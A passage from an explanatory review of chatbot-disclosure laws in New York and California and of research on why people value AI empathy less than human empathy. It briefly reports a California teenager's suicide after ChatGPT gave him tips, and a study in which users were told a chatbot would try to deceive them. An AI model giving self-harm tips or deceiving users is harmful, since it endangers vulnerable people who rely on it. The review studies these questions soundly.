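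The table compares the notices in the New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) with those in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), as first passed.

| Law | Who must get the notice | When | What it must say |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Every user | At the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues | The user is not communicating with a human |
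| California, all users | Anyone using a companion chatbot that would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human | No set time | The chatbot is artificially generated and not human |
| California, users the company knows are minors | All such users | At least every three hours in a continuing conversation | Take a break, and the chatbot is artificially generated and not human |

California also requires companies to tell users they know are minors that they are interacting with AI, whether or not anyone would be misled. An earlier version of the bill would have required reminders for every user at the start and every three hours, according to a California Assembly summary. The final version doesn't explain how to apply the "reasonable person" test, so Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), a law firm's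 guide, suggests that companies may want to show the notice even if they think most users already know they are talking to AI.

In September 2026 California passed a second law, amending the section that contains these notice rules (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The law adds time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips.

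Few users are likely to see the three-hour reminders, though these get the most attention. Conversations in the experiments lasted between 5 and 30 minutes, and even a long evening conversation with a chatbot usually ends before the three-hour mark. Most New York users will therefore get one notice a day under the law. Californian adults may see none if the chatbot is obviously a machine.

### "Not human" and "unable to feel"

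The New York State Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Models*, a bill from March 2025, would have made companies state that the companion was a computer program and not a human being, and then add, "It is unable to feel human emotion." Written notices would have needed bold capitals in at least 16-point type. The section now in force requires only a statement that the user is not communicating with a human.

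Like the labels in earlier experiments, a statement that a chatbot isn't human matters to people who might be deceived but tells other users nothing new. A statement that it can't feel is closer to Banks and Li's description of Jackie as having no mind, and it could change the views of people who already know they are using an AI. Xiam, the participant in Volpato and colleagues' study who thought some versions of Claude actually cared, would have no reason to dispute that Claude isn't human but might well dispute that it can't feel.

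In October 2026, New York's governor signed a law on chatbots for minors, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars companies from giving minors a chatbot whose replies suggest that it is human, is alive or experiences human emotions. It also covers flattery and unprompted questions about the user's emotions. The existing notices stay in place, but they can only contradict a chatbot that claims to love someone, whereas the new law is meant to prevent the claim.

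### Do reminders protect users or harm them?

The case for reminders is strongest for people who have become attached to chatbots. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) argues that users who form trusting, emotionally dependent relationships with chatbots may struggle to recognise when to doubt a reply, especially if they have mental health problems. A reminder might make such a user stop and think before, for example, following a chatbot's advice to cut off a relative.

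Pataranutaporn and colleagues' results give another reason to want some protection for users. People trusted the same chatbot more after reading a sentence or two that described it as caring, and a company could use such sentences to sell a bad chatbot. Pattie Maes, the study's senior author, told MIT News that "maybe we should prime people more to be careful". But the study also suggests that warnings are hard to get across, since most GPT-3 users who read that the chatbot would try to deceive them did not conclude that it was manipulative.

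In a February 2026 opinion paper, public health and media researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that repeatedly reminding people they're talking to a chatbot could backfire. UW-Milwaukee's summary of the paper, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, quotes Laestadius as saying it would be a mistake to assume that reminders will greatly reduce risks for people "who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation".

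The researchers worry most about people who turn to a chatbot because they are lonely or isolated. Reminding them that their only listener is not human could deepen their distress. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* adds that the risk probably depends on the topic and is lower in less emotional conversations. Campos-Castillo also points to a young person who died by suicide and whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. The case shows how dangerous such an attachment can become, but it does not show that a reminder made it worse, and supporters of reminders could cite it just as easily.

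Banks and Li object for a different reason. They argue that a notice may imply that the chatbot is mindless, reinforce already high skepticism, and so keep people from possible benefits. They suggest it might be better to leave users unsure whether an AI has a mind. Their experiment gives this argument little support. It tested a much stronger statement than "you are not communicating with a human", and every group received a description, so it is impossible to tell whether the "mindless" text lowered ratings or the "mind" text raised them. A lower opinion of Jackie is also not a harm in itself. Several regular users in Volpato and colleagues' study said that remembering that a chatbot has no feelings helped them decide how far to trust it.

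In the study of warning labels for sycophantic AI, telling people they were dealing with an AI changed none of their perceptions of it. This is the most direct evidence on a simple notice, and it counts against both large benefits and large harms. But it doesn't show how a notice affects someone in crisis who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them, according to Michigan State University (2026).

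Differences between state laws could provide some of this evidence. New York requires notices even for adults who know they are using an AI, California's 2025 law did not, and several other states will begin requiring them in 2027. Researchers could follow regular users in different states and compare changes in loneliness, dependence and time spent with the chatbot. This comparison would fail if companies showed everyone the same notice for simplicity, so a company could run a better test by randomly varying the timing and wording of notices among adult users outside the states that prescribe them.

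## Why the same words may count for less from a machine

Telling users that a chatbot isn't human could lower their opinion of it for several reasons. They may believe that a machine feels nothing and so its sympathy is false, or that kind words mean little when they take no effort. Some may expect a machine to miss what is unusual about their situation, and others may object to AI whatever it does. The reason matters because people could get over a general dislike of AI as it becomes familiar, but a better-written reply won't satisfy someone who wants another person to care.

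These explanations are compatible, since one reader can hold all these views at once, but they predict drops in different ratings and for different messages.

### A machine that cannot feel

Much of the research on mind perception builds on an online survey. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) had people compare 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. In each questionnaire, respondents judged all 78 possible pairs on a single question, such as which character was more able to feel pain. Across 2,399 completed questionnaires, the 18 mental capacities formed two groups, based on which ones people tended to ascribe together. "Experience" included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and joy, and "agency" included planning, memory, thought and self-control. Respondents credited God with a lot of agency but little experience.

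Recognising emotions was grouped with agency, so people can consistently believe that a chatbot notices sadness but has never been sad. If this belief causes the label effect, an AI label should lower ratings of emotional empathy most and barely change ratings of cognitive empathy. It should also lower ratings of motivational empathy if people think that caring about someone requires feelings.

People think chatbots have almost no capacity to feel. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 US adults to rate, from 0 to 100, how much AI systems, animals and objects could feel pain and pleasure. An adult human averaged 97 and a plate 4. ChatGPT's score was statistically indistinguishable from a rock's. Replika scored slightly higher than ChatGPT. Wysa, a mental health chatbot, did not clearly score higher than ChatGPT, even though participants had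 just read that it could hold "empathic text-based conversations". The highest-scoring machine, a robot puppy, averaged 17, far below an ant.

People may think about minds along more than two dimensions. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, call the two-dimension conclusion premature and propose three dimensions instead, which they call body, heart and mind. Their model would separate hunger from pride, which Gray and colleagues put together. Someone may be certain that software never gets hungry but less certain that it can't, in some sense, care.

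When users talk about chatbots' empathy, they mostly make the distinction the theory predicts. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants described chatbots' empathy as a programmed imitation. One said, "it can mimic empathy, but it can't actually have empathy". Most thought chatbots lack the inner emotional life needed to share a person's feelings or care about them.

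The experiments only partly support the idea that the same words count for less from a machine because it has no feelings. Rubin and colleagues found that labeling replies as AI-written lowered ratings of those that stressed shared feeling or care, but hardly affected those that stressed understanding. However, when readers thought an AI had written medical advice, they marked it down as much for reliability as for empathy, even though an adviser doesn't need feelings to be reliable.

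The belief that chatbots feel nothing also cannot explain much of the difference between people's reactions. Ladak and colleagues cite a national survey in which only 10% of Americans thought ChatGPT was sentient. Most people who welcome a chatbot's sympathy therefore probably agree with those who dislike it that the chatbot feels nothing, but disagree about whether that matters.

Making a chatbot seem more capable of feeling might not help. According to *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, people treat the ability to feel as a defining human trait, and a machine that seems to have it can unsettle them.

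### Sympathy with nobody behind it

A chatbot that writes "I'm so sorry" seems to report a feeling it doesn't have, so readers may object to the false statement as well as to the missing feeling. A calculator feels nothing either, but nobody calls it insincere, because it never claims to feel. If readers do object to the false statement, most of the penalty should disappear when a chatbot writes only "Losing a job often brings money worries too."

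*Watching AI Think* (2026) gives examples of this objection. Its chatbots displayed their "thinking" while users waited, and one version's thoughts were emotionally supportive. Some users who saw chatbots as tools called this "patronizing", "weird" or "inauthentic", and one said that the chatbot's attempt at sympathy "felt fake". Others compared the same chatbot to a friend, and one said that its pauses to think made the conversation feel "more real and human". Some people who had asked about a habit, rather than their feelings, found the sympathy unnecessary.

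A sender who is capable of feeling can seem inauthentic too. In *The illusion of empathy*, Dorigoni and Giardino (2025) had people evaluate messages responding to the birth of a child or a diagnosis of terminal illness, each attributed to a close friend, a florist, Google or ChatGPT. Naming ChatGPT caused the steepest drops in authenticity and moral respect, but other emotionally distant sources also lowered the value of a message. Readers apparently want the sender to have felt something about them, and a florist, like most human strangers, probably hasn't.

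Both experiments used imaginary situations. In one, people rated the message before and after learning its source, so some of the drop in ratings may have been disappointment that it didn't come from a friend. In the other, they knew the source from the start.

De Freitas and colleagues found that people felt far more heard by a caring chatbot than by a formal one. This suggests that false claims of care are not the main problem, since a chatbot that kept to practical help should otherwise have done better. The benefit of the caring chatbot's warmth outweighed any harm from sounding insincere, though a minority may have preferred the formal version.

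### What kind words reveal about the sender

Someone whose friend listens for an hour may feel better, and also learns that the friend will probably help again. Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University and one of Rubin's co-authors, argues in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) that people value empathy partly for this information. She argues that genuine empathy changes what people expect about closeness and future commitment, and that empathy does this less well when it takes little effort or is automated or outsourced.

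A calculation with invented numbers shows why cost matters. Suppose that half of your acquaintances care about you. After a bereavement, 80% of those who care write you a long, thoughtful message, and so do 20% of those who don't. The chance that someone who wrote one cares about you is:

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80

Now suppose that AI makes these messages so easy to write that 90% of the caring acquaintances and 80% of the others send one:

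0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.53

The messages may be better written than before, but receiving one now barely changes your estimate of the chance, which would have been 0.50 without it.

In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues tested a similar idea on messages between people. Participants imagined planning a neighbourhood event with a friend, then read a message from that friend. GPT-4 wrote all the messages, but only some carried a note saying that AI had helped write parts of them.

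In the first experiment, 119 people rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write as John did. The researchers divided the "warm" rating by the sum of the two ratings, much like the calculation above, so a score of 0.5 means the message gives no evidence about John's warmth. An apology scored 0.75 without the note and 0.50 with it. A message blaming the participant rose from 0.39 to 0.50 with the note, although that change could be due to chance.

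The second experiment, with 280 people, added thanks and boasts and asked directly how warm John seemed.

| John's message | Warmth without the AI note (1–7) | Warmth with the AI note | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 | −0.83 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 | −1.08 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 | +0.23 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 | +0.14 |

The note made John seem colder only when his words were kind. If people simply disliked AI, it should have made him seem colder whatever he wrote. The small rises for boasts and blame could be due to chance, and with about 35 people in each group, the true effect could even be a fall of up to about 0.4 points. That would still be much smaller than the falls for thanks and apologies.

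Participants who saw the note also suggested why John had used AI. About half of the reasons they gave were that he needed help finding the right words, and only 9 of 145 reflected badly on his character. They seem to have treated the AI-assisted apology as weak evidence of warmth, not as evidence that he was cold. But the note lowered ratings of John's competence more generally, from 4.70 to 4.09 across the four kinds of message.

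The signal account could also explain why some people find it easier to confide in machines. If a machine's kindness isn't evidence of what anyone thinks of you, its disapproval isn't either. The note had a similar effect on John's messages. This explanation also fits the finding that people who believed a computer was interviewing them were less afraid of being judged.

But John is a person, and people may believe he has a warm or cold character that the message can reveal. Applying these results to a chatbot requires a further inference, which two other findings make harder to justify.

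The human writers in most label experiments were strangers whom participants would never meet. Participants had no reason to expect future commitment from them, yet the human label still raised ratings. Some of Rubin and colleagues' participants even chose to wait for a person who would read their story but never reply. Perry could answer that people apply habits from friendship to strangers, just as they tip in restaurants they will never visit again. A better test would compare the label effect for a friend with the effect for a stranger. If Perry's account is right, the effect should be larger for the friend.

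The second difficulty is that findings about effort seem to conflict. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026), a conference abstract, reports experiments in which the effort that people saw in a human strongly predicted empathy, trust and support. But Wenger and colleagues' participants thought that more effort had gone into the AI's replies, and still mostly chose humans. They may have been rating how full and careful the text looked, whereas the signal Perry describes depends on how much effort a person put into writing it. That would reconcile the findings, but it would also mean that researchers can't test Perry's account just by asking how effortful a reply seems.

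Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, doubt that the value of empathy depends at all on what the giver gives up. They cite research in which people who learned that empathy was unlimited became more empathic, and more likely to hug someone from another group. They argue that the people who received those hugs would not value them less if they knew what the huggers had learned. But this is a guess about the recipients, and even someone with unlimited empathy gives up time to hug a stranger.

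### Missing what is particular about a person

In 2019, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge proposed that people resist medical AI because they expect it to ignore what is unusual about them, a belief known as uniqueness neglect. The more unusual people think their health is, the less willing they are to accept a diagnosis from AI. Something similar could happen with emotional support; a woman whose sister has stopped speaking to her may think no program could understand what that means in her family. One person interviewed about chatbots' empathy complained that the answers were limited to "an amalgamation of many people's different experiences".

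People may hold this belief partly because they overestimate how unusual they are. *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals* reports that people underestimate how many others share their moral outlook. They also expect AI to be less accurate about unusual outlooks, so they expect it to misjudge them.

The evidence from medicine is mixed. *Drivers and social implications of Artificial Intelligence adoption in healthcare* used two representative European samples during the COVID-19 pandemic. It found that whether people chose an AI doctor depended on whether they thought human doctors neglected their uniqueness, but found no sign that expecting AI to neglect it affected the choice.

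In *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, Americans chose between a human doctor and an AI clinic. The odds of choosing the clinic rose by 27% when the description promised careful attention to the patient's lifestyle, values and goals, roughly the difference between 44% and 50% of people choosing it. But the description also said that clinic staff would listen to the patient in a 45-minute interview, so patients may have wanted the human attention more than the personalised diagnosis.

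Uniqueness neglect, the belief that a machine ignores the details of a person's situation, seems to predict the wrong result for comforting replies. If Yin, Jia and Wakslak's participants had believed this of Bing Chat, labeling a reply as its work should have lowered ratings of accuracy more than other ratings, but it lowered them least. The belief may better explain why people avoid chatbots, since those who chose to wait for a human expected to be better understood before they had read anything.

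Knowing someone in detail is also different from caring about them more than about others. A chatbot could remember the sister's name, the date of the quarrel and everything the woman has written since, and still treat her like every other user. Tagesson and Stenseke imagine a personalised algorithm for which one person matters more than anyone else, and expect its care to seem authentic. It might, but a company could sell the same devotion to a million customers, and many of them would know that others were getting it too.

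### Objections to AI itself

Some readers would think less of almost anything labeled as AI, perhaps because they distrust new technology, worry about jobs or resent the companies that sell it. These readers should give lower ratings on every quality, including those that have nothing to do with feelings.

According to APS Observer, the review *AI-Generated Empathy* suggests that a general mistrust of machines is one cause of the penalty. APS Observer adds that people often see AI as morally questionable. *Did Artificial Intelligence Invade Humans?* compares resistance to medical AI with prejudice against outsiders. Patients in that study preferred human doctors even though they knew that AI could be as accurate as an expert, and the paper attributes this partly to a sense of threat. But the threats included loss of privacy and treatment that didn't suit the patient's own condition, which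 is close to uniqueness neglect. Both are practical concerns, and calling them prejudice assumes that they are unfounded.

Several findings do point to a general penalty. The AI label made medical advice seem less reliable, and the note on John's messages made him seem less competent. Consumers are also slightly averse to AI, on average, in areas such as finance. But the AI label did not affect how clear people found the medical advice, and it did not make messages less persuasive. Readers who were simply hostile to AI should have rated it lower on these measures too.

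Moral objections are particularly hard to detect in ratings. Someone who boycotts a clothing company because of how it treats workers may call its shirts ugly, and better shirts won't change their mind. Similarly, someone who thinks AI companies have stolen writers' work may rate a chatbot's sympathy as cold. Reis and colleagues asked participants whether AI would bring more opportunities than risks, but a pessimistic answer could come from someone who thinks AI is unethical or someone who thinks it is incompetent. Researchers could separate the two by describing the same chatbot to some participants as a commercial product and to others as a charity's project trained only on donated writing. If moral objections matter, telling participants that a reply came from AI should lower its ratings less when the chatbot is described as the charity's.

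### Is the lower rating a mistake?

Michael Inzlicht and Anat Perry have taken opposite sides on the value of AI empathy, though both co-wrote *AI-Generated Empathy*. They evidently agree on the main findings, so their dispute is about what AI's words are worth.

Readers who rate identical words differently depending on their source are mistaken only if the words are all that matters. For example, a woman can reasonably like her anniversary present less after learning that her husband's assistant chose it.

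In *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, Perry (2023) gives two reasons for valuing AI's empathy less. The first is that knowing AI generated the words destroys any sense that somebody is sharing your pain or joy. The second is that empathy takes neither time nor emotion from AI, so it can't show that you have "any unique importance". Tagesson and Stenseke quote both reasons to dispute them. *Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?* (Shteynberg, Halpern and colleagues, 2024), a letter Perry co-wrote, also takes the view that real care matters. Landes and Everett cite both works in *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It* when they call AI's empathy fake, arguing that current systems neither understand nor share people's feelings.

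*In praise of empathic AI*, by Michael Inzlicht, Daryl Cameron, Jason D'Cruz and Paul Bloom, asks whether AI's expressions of empathy do the recipient any good, and sets aside whether AI can have empathy. It points out that human empathy is often poor, since people avoid empathising with strangers, get tired of it and favour their own ethnic or religious group. ChatGPT did not seem to have these faults when the researchers tried it with prompts based on classic experiments, though this was an informal test of one chatbot.

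Their best reply to Perry is that many people can't get real care when they need it. Someone who is awake and frightened at three in the morning gains little from knowing that a friend's sympathy would be worth more. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* adds that people feel about equally heard by humans and AI when the responses are labeled truthfully, so AI support can still help people even if they value it less because it comes from a machine.

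Perry's side can answer that empathy provides more than feeling heard today. Ong told the Association for Psychological Science that empathy between people also strengthens their relationship, which gives them someone to ask for help later. A chatbot can offer another conversation but not practical help such as a drive to hospital. Ong also worries that people who take every problem to AI won't learn to cope by themselves.

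Inzlicht and colleagues concede much of this, including that people may feel most cared for when someone has made an effort for them in particular. They also warn that tireless sympathy from AI could make friends seem inadequate, that people could get out of practice at empathising, and that unconditional support could encourage harmful behaviour. Their case therefore depends partly on long-term effects that short experiments can't measure.

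Landes and Everett object to the idea that AI empathy is acceptable because it is better than nothing. They argue that this treats empathy as a product, which companies can use to pacify customers or to avoid training staff. A hospital that buys a cheap chatbot might then employ fewer people to comfort patients, so the chatbot would be part of the reason patients had nothing better. Landes and Everett would rather use AI to train people, for example by having it play a patient in practice conversations. That could make future doctors kinder, but it wouldn't help people who need support now.

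Tagesson and Stenseke argue against Perry on different grounds, saying that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on the recipient's attitude. A parent's empathy is good for a child whether or not the child believes in it, and therapy can be valuable even to people whose dislike of psychologists keeps them away. Attitudes to AI can also change, as when people who read that a chatbot cared found it more empathetic. But the example of the parent also supports Perry, because the parent really does care, whatever the child believes. If a chatbot doesn't care, changing its users' attitudes would give them a false belief about it without making it care.

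In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, the Dartmouth psychologist Mark Thornton compares language models to the wisdom of crowds. In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton collected hundreds of guesses at an animal's weight at a livestock fair and found that their average was remarkably accurate, because individual errors cancelled out. Thornton suggests that a language model does something similar with human writing. One friend may change the subject when you mention a diagnosis and another may start talking about an aunt's operation, but a reply based on millions of examples is likely to avoid both mistakes. "We are getting a synthesis of human empathy," he told the Association for Psychological Science.

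This would explain how a machine that doesn't care can outscore people who do. It also gives readers who took good wording as a sign that someone cared a reason to lower their ratings when they see the label. But a good synthesis is still useful. Galton's average would have helped anyone who wanted to know the animal's weight, and a sensible suggestion about the sister may help the woman no matter who wrote it. The interviewee who complained about an amalgamation of other people's experiences had much the same view of how chatbots work as Thornton, but saw it as a limitation.

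Thornton's second comparison is with placebos. Many people would object to a doctor who secretly prescribed sugar pills, even if the patients felt better. Thornton argues that, similarly, even clear benefits may not justify using AI for empathy. Inzlicht and colleagues can reply that they also reject deception. They insist that users should know the empathy comes from a source that, by most intuitions, has no real emotions, so those users are more like patients who know they are taking a placebo.

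Knowing this may not settle the matter. One participant in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* was sure that AI has no empathy, but said "you kind of get to fake yourself into believing" that it does, because that is more comforting. If the comfort depends on this pretence, a notice doesn't entirely remove Thornton's objection. Inzlicht and colleagues compare it to becoming absorbed in the life of a television character, which few people would call being deceived. But unlike a television character, a chatbot replies to users, who may ask it for advice on decisions as serious as whether to leave a marriage.

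Whether the same words count for less from a machine may depend on what someone needs. Schaich Borg and Read (2024) argue in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* that different uses call for different parts of empathy, and they illustrate this with three medical examples. A patient who is nervous about a scan may only need a program that detects the worry and explains the procedure. Someone whose child has died may need a person willing to share the grief, in which case it would be reasonable to rate a machine's condolences lower.

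Whether people are right to discount a chatbot's words depends partly on what they are judging. If empathy includes sharing a feeling, and the chatbot feels nothing, readers are right to call its sympathy less empathic than the same words from a person. But expecting a conversation with a chatbot to do nothing for one's loneliness is a prediction, and in De Freitas and colleagues' first experiment people's predictions were too pessimistic.
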